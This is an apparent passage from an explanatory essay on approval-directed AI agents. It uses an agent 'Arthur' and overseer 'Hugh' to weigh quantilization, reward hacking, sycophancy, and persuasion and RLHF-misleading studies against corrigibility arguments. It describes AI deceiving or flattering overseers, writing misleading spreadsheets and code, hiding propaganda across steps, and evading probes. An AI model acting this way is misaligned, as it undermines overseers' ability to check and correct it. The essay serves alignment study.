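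Arthur could instead ask Hugh whenever its predictor is uncertain. This helps with the bridge that might collapse, where the predictor is uncertain, but it helps less in Yudkowsky's case, where the predictor is confidently wrong. Training several predictors separately and asking Hugh when they disagree could help detect overconfidence. If five predictors make independent errors, averaging their predictions cuts the expected error for the top-rated of 1,000 equally good actions from 3.2 to about 1.4. But predictors that learn from the same ratings are likely to share blind spots, so they could agree on a wrong answer.

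### Choosing among good actions at random

Another remedy is to stop always choosing the action with the highest predicted rating. In 2015 Taylor proposed "quantilization", in which an agent starts from a collection of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by predicted rating, and picks at random from the top portion. If the top portion is 1%, no action becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was in the original collection, however wrong the predictor is.

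If one in 100,000 of the million actions is harmful and gets a perfect rating, Arthur would almost certainly choose a harmful one by taking the highest-rated action. A quantilizer picks at random from the top 10,000, which include about 10 harmful actions, so its risk is about 0.1%. It gives up some quality in return. If quality and ordinary errors vary equally, an action from the top 1% is on average 1.9 standard deviations better than a typical one, compared with 3.4 for the best-looking of a million ordinary actions.

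The remaining risk adds up over many decisions. If the risk is 0.1% per decision, the chance of at least one harmful action in 1,000 decisions is about 63%. Arthur could lower this by choosing from a larger share of actions, such as the top 10%, but its choices would then be more like an ordinary person's.

Quantilization also needs a starting collection that is mostly safe. Ryan Carey, commenting on Christiano's crater argument, thought it might hold for an agent that samples from the kinds of actions humans take. He expected an agent that optimizes freely to find extreme actions nobody had foreseen, some of them catastrophic. Emails people have written make a reasonable starting collection for an email assistant. But few people have ever taken the actions an agent would need to invent a new technology, and the unusual ideas that quantilization makes less likely may be the ones Hugh wants.

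### Getting fresh ratings

Hugh can also rate the actions Arthur prefers, so that the predictor learns from its mistakes. This directs Hugh's effort to where errors are concentrated, because Arthur chooses the action with the highest predicted rating. A reader of *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* asked what corrects an agent guided by imagined approval when that approval departs from what is actually good. In Arthur's case, the real Hugh can correct it by rating Arthur's preferred actions.

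Correcting one rating isn't enough. In the example with a million equally good actions, the predictor overrates the winner by 4.9 standard deviations and the runner-up by about 4.7. If Hugh corrects the winner's rating, Arthur chooses the runner-up, which is nearly as overrated. Fresh ratings work only if the predictor generalizes from them, for example by predicting that Hugh will dislike every reply that reveals a client's figures, not just the one he saw.

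Hugh also has to see the mistake early enough. If he reviews a random 1% of Arthur's proposals, as in Christiano's later procedure, about 99 harmful actions will go through on average before he catches one. That may be tolerable when the harm is a rude email and a client's complaint would alert him sooner. If an action can't be undone, Hugh would have to review it before Arthur carries it out, and Arthur would have to know which actions are irreversible.

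## Can it win approval by misleading the overseer?

Suppose Arthur's approval predictor correctly predicts how Hugh would rate every action, including the ones he would rate too highly because he misunderstood them. Arthur takes the action with the highest rating, so if a misleading action would please Hugh most, Arthur takes it. Hugh's rating is then sincere and nobody has altered it, but it is wrong because he misunderstood the action.

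An action can look better than it is. Arthur might build a tidy spreadsheet with a formula that leaves out one client, and Hugh, who doesn't check formulas, would rate it 0.9. A persuasive description can also raise an action's rating. Hugh might rate a bare proposal to drop a supplier at 0.4, but give it 0.8 after reading Arthur's confident paragraph about the supplier's finances. A series of actions can change Hugh's standards. If Arthur's contract summaries leave out a little more every week, Hugh may stop expecting them to mention penalty clauses.

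### What one-step choice removes

An agent that chooses one step at a time has no reason to try to change Hugh's standards. Suppose a thorough summary gets 0.8 and a thin one gets 0.7, but after seeing a thin one Hugh expects less and rates every later thorough summary 0.9. Over five weeks, writing only thorough summaries earns 5 × 0.8 = 4.0, while starting with a thin one earns 0.7 + 4 × 0.9 = 4.3. An agent that maximizes its total rating would start with the thin summary. Arthur compares only the immediate ratings, 0.8 and 0.7, and writes the thorough one. People's ratings do seem to depend somewhat on what they saw earlier. In the virtual-dog experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues, people rated the start of a roundabout route higher if they had earlier watched the dog do worse.

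Hugh's standards can still slip as a side effect of Arthur's choices. Suppose a summary gets 0.8, or 0.85 if it opens by praising Hugh's judgment, so Arthur adds the praise. If the flattery makes Hugh read less carefully, a thin summary may get the top rating the following week, and Arthur will then write one. A predictor that learns from recent ratings will pick up this drift, even though Arthur never chose a step for its effect on later ratings.

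The agent still has a reason to mislead Hugh with its current action, as it would under MONA. The spreadsheet and the paragraph about the supplier both raise the rating of the action itself. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, in which a chatbot tells users what they want to hear. It can do this in a single reply.

Arthur may be able to win approval by misleading only a simulated Hugh. One reader of Christiano's original post imagined a very powerful computer that shows a simulated Hugh a detailed description of each possible action and lets him turn a dial to approve. The reader expected the search to find a sequence of actions that brainwashes him. The reply was that a search over single actions would find only single actions that lead him to approve, and that the sequence would do its damage when the computer described it, rather than when Arthur carried it out. This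 is somewhat reassuring, but Arthur could still do something useless or harmful because its description happened to be hypnotic.

### The novel with a message

Richard Ngo argues that one-step training may not prevent manipulation across several steps. His example is an AI that learns to write bestselling novels one paragraph at a time, on the assumption that no single paragraph can manipulate the overseer. The AI plans a good novel with a lot of pro-AI propaganda spread over many paragraphs, then submits the first paragraph.

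Suppose an AI is writing a book and plans to include propaganda aimed at its overseer after the first paragraph. To judge how much the first paragraph will help the book, the overseer has to predict what the AI will write next. If the prediction is detailed enough, it includes the propaganda, which influences the overseer to rate the first paragraph slightly higher. Training then reinforces the reasoning that produced that paragraph, including the plan to manipulate the overseer.

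Ngo argues that the overseer would have to examine the propaganda closely enough to estimate its effect on readers, because an overseer who only predicted that the book would contain propaganda wouldn't know whether it helped the book sell. Ngo also assumes that overseers can't tell in advance what will manipulate them, so they can't just avoid the dangerous passages. If they could, one-step training would have no advantage over ordinary RL.

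A vague forecast would protect the overseer, but Ngo thinks it would also make the AI less capable, because the overseer couldn't reward any plan that depended on details missing from the forecast. A forecast could protect the overseer without this loss if manipulation needed more precise details than honest work does. Ngo doesn't rule this out but suspects the opposite, because a rocket can fail if one bolt is the wrong type, whereas propaganda can work even if the wording changes.

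How serious this is depends on how the overseer makes the forecast. An overseer who only expects chapter 12 to contain propaganda is unlikely to be persuaded by it, but one who runs a copy of the AI in a simulator and reads chapter 12 is exposed to the propaganda itself. Ngo uses the simulator to make the argument intuitive, although he admits that it stretches the meaning of one-step training. His argument is therefore most convincing for overseers who rely on simulated outcomes, which already bring back much of the incentive to hack.

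Rohin Shah's advice to rate actions before a manipulative plan has time to finish doesn't answer Ngo, because here the manipulation happens inside the forecast. Shah has a better reply to Ngo's assumption that an overseer rates an action by estimating its consequences. He says that people mostly follow learned habits and rules of thumb, and predict consequences only when they face something new. For example, most people reject killing one person to give organs to five others, and he doubts that they reach that judgment by comparing outcomes. Similarly, an overseer could mark down hidden propaganda as dishonest without working out its effect on sales.

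Shah conceded that an overseer would probably have to focus on consequences when training a more intelligent agent, though his plan is for the overseer to be more capable than the agent. Ngo thought the answer would depend on how AI assistants help the overseer.

### Copying the overseer instead

Evan Hubinger thinks Ngo's argument doesn't apply to one version of Christiano's program. In that version, the overseer writes an answer independently, possibly with help from AI assistants, and never evaluates the agent's answer. Training scores the agent by how closely its answer matches the overseer's.

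If Hugh would have answered the supplier question with "keep them until June", Arthur does best by writing something close to that. A brilliant argument for dropping the supplier scores badly because Hugh wouldn't have written it. Hugh may think hard about the consequences of his own answer, but he never has to predict the consequences of Arthur's, so Arthur's later words can't distort that prediction.

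Ngo called this a reasonable point, and accepted that imitation could in theory train a superhuman agent without this problem, because the agent would copy an overseer who has many assistants. But he didn't expect imitation to compete with other machine learning methods. Imitation also lacks the main attraction of approval, which is that Hugh can recognize a good answer he would never have written.

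Hubinger's solution works only if the agent copies an overseer who doesn't manipulate anyone. Abram Demski pointed out that an agent trained one step at a time to imitate a far-sighted RL agent is no safer than the agent it imitates. The RL agent might take early steps toward fooling a human judge, and a good copy would take them too. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction. But imitators that don't cause extinction could still deceive people in ordinary ways, since people mislead each other too.

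### Wrong answers that convince people

Existing AI systems give some idea how easily approval rewards misleading behavior. Developers trained many of them partly on human approval, but none is a pure approval-directed agent. A chatbot doesn't list possible replies and predict how a particular overseer would rate each after careful thought, and its training also includes large amounts of text and example answers that have nothing to do with ratings.

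Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this kind of training makes a model better or only more convincing. They used two small language models with about 7 billion parameters each. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve difficult coding problems. The researchers compared each model before and after reinforcement learning, using three different training rewards:

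- a model that predicted people's judgments of similar answers and arguments;
- a model that predicted votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' replies;
- for programs, whether the code passed the two simplest tests of each problem, which imitated the tests that people tended to write.

They then hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students with programming experience to judge the code. The judges had 3 minutes per answer or 10 minutes per program, earned more when they were right, and didn't know which version of the model they were judging. The last two columns below show how often they accepted an answer as correct when both versions of the model got the problem wrong.

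| Training reward | Rise in overall approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Two simple code tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy barely improved. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded answers that were actually correct, accuracy improved and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem was therefore probably caused by the flawed rewards rather than by reinforcement learning itself.

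The answers are an example of persuasive description. Before training, the model sometimes started by defending one option and ended by defending the other. After training, it argued consistently and supported wrong answers with selected quotations or invented statistics that people believed. One judge accepted a wrong answer because the "statement and statistics" supported it.

The programs misled the judges without any accompanying argument. Training made the model's programs harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, so the judges fell back on writing a few tests. Wrong programs often passed all of them, even though the model had never seen those tests. The judges didn't make these mistakes through lack of effort, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's (558 seconds versus 540).

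Each answer or program was complete in one step, so choosing one step at a time wouldn't have prevented any of this. The study's main limit is that judges had only a short time to check work that can take much longer. Hugh's considered judgment might be better, but the same pressure would then favor whatever errors he still misses after a few hours.

### Where flattery comes from

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of its chatbot models, because the updated model flattered users too much. This shows that a widely used system can become noticeably more sycophantic from one version to the next, but it doesn't show how much of the sycophancy in chatbots generally comes from people's ratings.

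The usual explanation for sycophancy is that people prefer replies that agree with them. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons collected by the AI company Anthropic. Matching the user's views was among the features that best predicted which reply people preferred, and people sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic reply over a correct one. The paper also describes a study of 11 models, which protected users' self-image more than human advisers did, by 45 percentage points on average. When two people were in a moral conflict, the models sided with whichever one was asking in 48% of cases.

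Later measurements make the preference for agreeable replies look weaker. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how agreeable each reply was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement, since agreeing with a user who is right isn't a fault. In HH-RLHF, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points for Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 for Community Alignment, a set of comparisons by people in five countries. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

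The gaps for invalid moral or personal claims are more troubling. Preferred replies leaned towards agreement by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and by 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but leaned against it by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. The results seem to depend a great deal on who gives the ratings and what the researchers ask them to do. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that a model could learn to associate agreement with reward when users are right, then agree with users who are wrong.

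A small average preference can still have a large effect on an agent that always takes the top-rated action. If Hugh would rate agreement at 0.51 and an equally good but critical reply at 0.50, Arthur will agree every time. The 10.6-point gap is therefore a poor guide to how often such an agent would flatter people.

Most sycophancy may not begin with training on comparisons. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy in three small open models whose developers had published a copy after each stage of training. The stages included learning from general text, instruction tuning on example requests and responses, and then training on preferred and rejected replies. The researchers tested whether the models abandoned correct answers under pressure, echoed users' opinions, and protected users' self-image.

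On the test of self-image, the three models' scores averaged 47% after the first stage, 78% after instruction tuning, and 79% after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that choices about earlier training data matter more than users' preferences.

This is good evidence that the preference stage isn't the only cause of sycophancy, at least in these models. It is weaker evidence about Arthur. The preference stage used methods such as direct preference optimization, which learn from pairs of replies that someone has already compared, so the models had little chance to discover new replies that raters would overrate. In the question-answering experiment, the model kept generating answers and training favored those that scored well, which is closer to searching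 for weaknesses in Hugh's judgment.

Knowing more about the overseer may also make flattery easier. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with a profile of the user placed directly before the user's message, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points. They didn't train the models for this. An accurate approval predictor needs detailed information about Hugh, which an agent could also use to tell him what he wants to hear.

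### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence on how well an AI could persuade Hugh if it tried. It reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something unrelated.

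The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid to prepare for about 8 hours, and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved people by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the AI moved people 4.6 points more than they did. The AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. Coaching the debaters with the same AI narrowed their gap with it but didn't close it.

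The AI won largely by saying more. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people were hardly more likely to feel their partner had lied when more of the claims were false.

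In the last experiment, the AI and a group of canvassers asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

The researchers had instructed these models to persuade, so the results show what AI can do rather than what approval training makes it do. Hugh may also be harder to persuade than someone answering a paid survey, because he knows the subject and has a reason to be suspicious. But the AI's lead over human persuaders was still 5.4 points among listeners who knew more about the issue, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less.

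When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again 5 to 10 months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. One conversation is therefore unlikely to change Hugh's standards permanently. But these experiments didn't test repeated persuasion by the same AI, so we can't assume the same of an assistant that talks to him every day.

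### Rating first, without the sales pitch

Hugh can rate an action before Arthur carries it out, as in Christiano's review procedure, so that its effects can't sway him. But the proposal may still mislead him. Hugh would approve the spreadsheet with the missing client just as readily before Arthur used it as afterwards, and he could no longer hear the client complain before rating it. The more capable Arthur is, the better it will be at producing proposals with faults that show up only in use.

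Hugh can also refuse to read Arthur's case for the action. Farquhar and colleagues say that letting an agent explain why its action is a good idea before the overseer rates it can make single-step reward hacking more likely. Without the paragraph about the supplier, Hugh rates the proposal 0.4. But if the supplier really is about to go bankrupt, that rating is wrong, and Arthur can't tell him why. Refusing explanations does the most harm when the agent knows something the overseer doesn't, which is also when the overseer most needs help.

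A compromise is to limit how much Arthur can write. In the debate experiments, this limit removed the AI's advantage over the best human persuaders, but the AI was still as persuasive as coached champions. Someone else, such as a separate AI system that gains nothing if Hugh approves, could also write the explanation. That system would have to understand the proposal as well as Arthur does, and it might share Arthur's mistakes.

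Many actions also include text that can persuade Hugh to approve them. He can't rate an email, a report or a plan without reading it. In MONA's loan experiment, an agent trained with ordinary RL learned to pass information through the tone of a plain summary. A more capable agent could persuade Hugh through its choice and order of facts, leaving no separate argument for him to remove.

### Giving the overseer what the agent knows

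"Informed oversight" means giving the overseer whatever the agent knows that bears on an action. Hugh would see the accounts Arthur read before recommending that he drop the supplier, the alternatives Arthur rejected, and any signs that the recommendation was wrong. Christiano hopes the overseer need only stay fairly close to the agent in ability. That depends on informed oversight, because overseers can't correct mistakes they lack the information to notice.

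Hugh can read the same documents and notes as Arthur, or ask assistants to read them for him. But much of what a neural network knows is in its internal numbers, which nobody can read directly. If Hugh asks Arthur what it knows, Arthur also chooses that answer by predicting how Hugh would rate it.

Researchers can use a "probe", a simple classifier, to look for signs of a particular property in a model's internal activity. One probe had almost perfectly detected bad code from a model deliberately trained to write it. Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on their own programming model, and it did little better than guessing. They suggest that deception that emerges from ordinary training may look different inside the model from planted deception. The model may also not have represented its wrong programs as wrong, in which case the probe had no hidden knowledge to find.

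An overseer who has all the relevant information may still be misled. In that study, the people judging answers had the passage, and the people judging programs could read and run all the code. They still accepted many wrong answers and programs because they lacked time or skill. With a more capable agent, Hugh could have every fact that Arthur has and still fail to see what follows from them.

Ngo suggests watching whether an agent changes its plans when the overseer starts paying more attention. If Arthur drops his proposal about the supplier as soon as Hugh asks for the accounts, the proposal was probably manipulative, and Hugh could go back and lower its rating. The test doesn't require access to Arthur's thoughts, but it works only if Arthur notices the extra attention and reacts to it. An agent capable enough to expect the test could keep to its plan, or mislead Hugh only when it was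 confident that he would find nothing in the accounts.

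## Is approval what the overseer wants?

Hugh can understand an action and sincerely rate it highly even though he doesn't want it. Suppose Arthur predicts Hugh's ratings perfectly and nobody has misled Hugh. Late one evening, after a quarrel with his sister, Hugh asks Arthur to answer her last message. He would rate a cutting reply at 0.9 that night and at 0.2 the next morning. By then he has calmed down but learned nothing new about the message or his sister.

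Some users of real chatbots have had similar regrets. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, or lead the user to hand over moral judgments or personal decisions to the AI. Some users regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for this kind of harm got a thumbs-up more often than average.

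Severe cases were rare, and the most common type appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. The people who regretted their messages may not have been the ones who pressed thumbs-up, so the study doesn't measure how often one person's opinion changes overnight. It does suggest that quick ratings are a poor way to screen out conversations people may later regret.

### How long should Hugh think?

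Christiano's original rule deals with the angry message, because Arthur predicts the rating Hugh would give after thinking at length. But in the original post on Arbital, Christiano worries that thinking for a very long time, or finding himself inside a thought experiment, might change his priorities. He might care less about the real world or become convinced that he was living in a simulation.

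A Hugh who has reflected for a thousand years might be asked whether Arthur should renew his passport. If he now believes that the passport and the border are simulated, he might rate renewing the passport and forgetting it at 0.5 each. Arthur would predict both ratings correctly and have no reason to renew it.

Christiano considers this problem much less severe for approval than for his earlier formal definition of reflection. He addresses it by limiting Hugh's reflection to a few hours, ideally spent at a desk "under completely normal conditions". But Hugh would then have only an afternoon for a decision that needs a month of study. Hugh's rating could also change more than once. He might reject the cutting reply after three hours, then approve of it again after a week of remembering old grievances. The designer has to choose when the reflection should stop. One practical option is to ask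 Hugh how long he wants. He might want a night for a family quarrel and a minute for a lunch order.

Some philosophers define a person's good by informed preference, meaning what the person would want if they had all the relevant information and reasoned well. They face a similar difficulty, because gathering the information can change the person. After a month of studying wine, Hugh might want a bottle that he would find sour today. The philosopher Peter Railton dealt with this in 1986 by asking what the informed person would want his actual, uninformed self to want. For Arthur, this means that the imagined Hugh should choose a wine for the real Hugh, not for himself. Critics reply that a fully informed person might be too different from the original to judge well on his behalf. This objection mostly doesn't apply to a Hugh who has thought for only a few hours, because he has hardly changed.

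The wording of the question matters too. In 2014 Christiano imagined asking Hugh how good an action is. In his 2017 essay *Corrigibility*, the question is how happy the person would be if the agent took the action. Hugh might rate a dental appointment 0.9 on the first question and 0.2 on the second.

### Manners, rules and blame

Christiano advises Hugh to rate actions by their expected consequences, but people often judge them in other ways. In Shah's organ-transplant example, Hugh would refuse to kill one person to save five.

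Whether Hugh's refusal is a mistake depends partly on whether more information would change it. He would probably still refuse even if he knew that all five patients would live and that nobody would ever find out. So the refusal seems to be part of what he wants, which is an assistant that doesn't murder people as well as a world in which more people survive. The designer of a goal-directed agent would have to write that limit into the goal, whereas an approval-directed agent gets it from Hugh's ratings.

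An overseer's first ratings can overstate how much he cares about manners. Suppose a client complains about a wrong invoice, and Arthur, the agent, can send either a gracious apology or a corrected invoice with no greeting. Hugh, the overseer, rates the apology at 0.8 and the bare invoice at 0.6, because the rudeness stands out to him. He still cares about manners, but he reverses the ratings if someone points out that the apology leaves the client with the wrong bill.

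Ratings driven by fear of blame are harder to classify. Suppose a company server is failing on Sunday night. The rules require the manager's authorization for a restart, but nobody can reach the manager. Restarting immediately has a 95% chance of saving the data, and waiting until Monday has a 60% chance. Hugh rates waiting 0.8 and restarting 0.4 because he wants to keep his job and nobody can blame him for following the rules. He already knows the odds, so explaining them won't change his mind. Arthur waits, which is what Hugh wants but may be bad for the company.

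Asking Hugh to explain his ratings may not reveal what he wants either. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared people's stated reasons for wanting AI help with some emails to their actual preferences about which emails to get help with. People often mentioned quality and the need for a personal touch, but neither predicted their preferences. The paper suggests that people give reasons that fit their image of themselves as careful professionals. If Hugh rates actions by the reasons he would be comfortable giving, Arthur may leave him to write emails he would rather hand over.

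### Three raters and one decision

Hugh's employer had no say in the server decision, because an approval-directed agent considers other people only as far as its overseer does. Sharma and colleagues describe users who had Claude write their romantic messages word for word, with instructions on when to send them and tactics for psychological manipulation. The users accepted these scripts with little or no change and may have been happy with them, but the recipients had no chance to rate them.

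A designer could give more people a say, but would then need a rule for combining their ratings. Suppose Hugh, Priya and Tom run a small firm and share Arthur. A client wants a job finished by Monday, but the staff have Friday off. All three partners rate the options honestly:

| Action | Hugh | Priya | Tom | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel the day off | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.3 |
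| Ask the client for more time | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.53 | 0.1 |
| Hire a freelancer | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.4 |

If Arthur takes the action with the highest average rating, it cancels the day off. If it takes the action that most partners rate highest, it asks the client for more time, the first choice of Priya and Tom. If it avoids any action that a partner strongly dislikes, it hires a freelancer, which no partner rates below 0.4. Arthur has predicted all nine ratings correctly, but it can't work out from them which rule to use.

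Averages also depend on how people use the scale. If Hugh used high numbers more sparingly and gave canceling the day off 0.7, its average would fall to 0.50 and Arthur would ask for more time, even though Hugh's order of preference would be the same. Hugh and the others therefore have a reason to exaggerate.

Using only the order of the ratings avoids that problem but can leave no winner. Suppose Tom changes his mind and rates hiring a freelancer at 0.7 and asking for more time at 0.6. Each option is now somebody's first choice. If the partners vote on two options at a time, asking for more time beats canceling the day off, hiring a freelancer beats asking for more time, and canceling the day off beats hiring a freelancer.

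The partners could leave the decision to Hugh and ask him to be fair, but Arthur would then follow Hugh's idea of fairness. They could also put someone else in charge. A reader of *Corrigibility* raised the case of an AI that enforces an agreement between two parties and can't do its job if either of them can overrule it. One reply was that a court could oversee the AI, although someone would still have to decide how to set up the court.

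### What Hugh will want later

Even if Hugh is the only person affected, he may want something different next month. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tracked people's opinions of a chatbot over four weeks. They assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to it for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions warm and eager to form a relationship, and others cold and formal.

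After the first conversation, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. Yet people became sadder about ending their conversations as the month went on, and this sadness grew faster with the warm versions. Four weeks of conversations had no discernible benefit for their mental or social health.

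Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences developers typically use for training overestimate how much people will approve of this behavior in the long run. But people still preferred the warm versions after twenty conversations, so an agent that followed the later ratings would have made the same choice as one that followed the first. People rated the warm and cold versions about equally helpful. The lack of a health benefit is a failure only if people were hoping for one, and someone who wanted pleasant company may have got it.

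The same question arises with advice. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (*People readily follow personal advice from AI*, 2025) had people talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. About three quarters of them said they followed its advice. Two to three weeks later, the group's well-being was no better than that of people who had chatted with GPT-4o about hobbies. This is only weak evidence that people wanted the wrong advice, since a good career decision can take years to improve someone's life.

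In a more direct comparison from the shopping experiments by Liang and colleagues, 200 people rated a chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase met their requirements. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback had learned to mislead its customers, and its average rating fell from 3.74 out of 5 to 2.65. The one trained with hindsight scored 3.69 before and 3.71 after, although 23% of its buyers still said they would return the item. Immediate ratings of an honest adviser may therefore be quite accurate on average, at least when the outcome is as simple as whether a television has the right screen.

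An assistant can also change what people want just by doing its job. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes an experiment in which people shared an emotional experience with either an AI or a human stranger. Afterward, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The AI group also found the AI more supportive than they had expected, whichever partner they had originally wanted. Their choice alone doesn't show whether they had learned something about AI, which would make their new preference better informed than the old one, or had acquired a new taste.

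*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a test called "reflective endorsement", which judges a course of events by the preferences a person has at the end of it. Hugh might rate an hour of piano practice at 0.3 tonight but be glad of it in five years. But if this were the only test, a course of events that left Hugh completely dependent on Arthur, and content with that, would also pass. An agent that tried to maximize Hugh's approval in five years would have a reason to make him easy to please, an incentive it would not have if it chose its actions one step at a time.

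Hugh can instead include his own forecast in the rating he gives now. If he expects to be glad that he practiced, he can rate the practice at 0.8 even though he would rather watch television. This works for changes he can foresee. He is less likely to foresee that a year of talking to Arthur every evening will make him less interested in seeing his friends.

### Is it enough to keep the overseer in charge?

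In *Corrigibility*, Christiano argues that the agent only has to be close enough to what Hugh wants that it keeps him informed, in effective control and able to correct mistakes. He calls such an agent "corrigible". Approval therefore doesn't need to capture everything Hugh values. If Arthur sends the cutting reply and Hugh regrets it, Hugh can tell Arthur to hold angry messages until the morning. Arthur will do so because Hugh now prefers it, and neither of them needs a theory of how anger affects judgment.

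Christiano contrasts this with an agent that shares the overseer's long-term values and accepts correction only because it serves those values. If the agent has those values slightly wrong, correction interferes with its goals, and it works against the overseer. An approval-directed agent with a slightly wrong picture of Hugh helps him correct it, so Christiano expects any behavior inside his "crater" to improve.

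Arthur still has to predict that Hugh wants to stay in control. Christiano thinks this is fairly easy, because recognizing that a plan would mislead someone is simpler than inventing the plan. He sets aside whether the predictor is reliable in unfamiliar situations. For that problem he suggests adversarial training, which means training the predictor on examples chosen to make it fail.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, formally define one kind of corrigibility, which they call "shutdown instructability". They prove that an agent with this property shuts down when it should, preserves human autonomy and avoids harming its user. This supports the idea that control can protect Hugh without a full account of his values. The proof doesn't show that training on approval produces such an agent, and its guarantee against harm covers only the user, not Hugh's sister.

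Christiano's defense also assumes that the overseer wants to be in charge. Sharma and colleagues found users who called Claude "Master", asked its permission for basic decisions and told it that it knew better than they did. If one of these users were the overseer, an approval-directed agent would take control, because the overseer would rate that highly. Sharma and colleagues don't consider deference harmful in itself, and they suggest that the high ratings in their data could reflect a lasting human desire to defer. An agent that satisfied this desire might give people what they want, but those people would no longer be checking it for mistakes.

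Corrections must also come before the harm is permanent, and Hugh must be able to recognize what needs correcting. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, a 2022 reply to Christiano, points out that the overseer may be wrong about his own values, if that is possible. He might give too much weight to a current ideology, or prefer advisers who reinforce his existing beliefs. Arthur would then learn to keep opposing arguments from him, so Hugh could have complete control over Arthur and still never find anything to correct.

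Christiano's defense leads to good values as well as obedient AI only if people's mistaken values tend to correct themselves. The reply argues that if they do, an agent that learned those values slightly wrong might also end up with good ones, so keeping the overseer in charge would lose some of its advantage over the "ambitious" learner. That seems too quick, because Hugh's ability to change his mind is of little use if an AI is already pursuing his old values and won't adopt the new ones. One commenter similarly said that Christiano's approach aims to prevent wrong preferences from becoming permanent. The author answered that an overseer who refuses to hear criticism can make his own mistakes permanent, and that people might notice such a flaw more easily by inspecting the values an AI had learned.

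Another commenter asked whether a long series of steps, each of which seemed reasonable at the time, could lead to a future that people today would find terrible. In the extreme case, everyone ends up content with an electrode in the brain's pleasure center. People today would object, but they might also object to the choices of much wiser descendants whose reasons they couldn't follow. To decide which group to trust, the commenter suggested imagining people slightly more intelligent than either, giving them all the facts, and asking them to choose. This is a version of Christiano's hypothetical overseer, and it depends on those people's priorities surviving the process.
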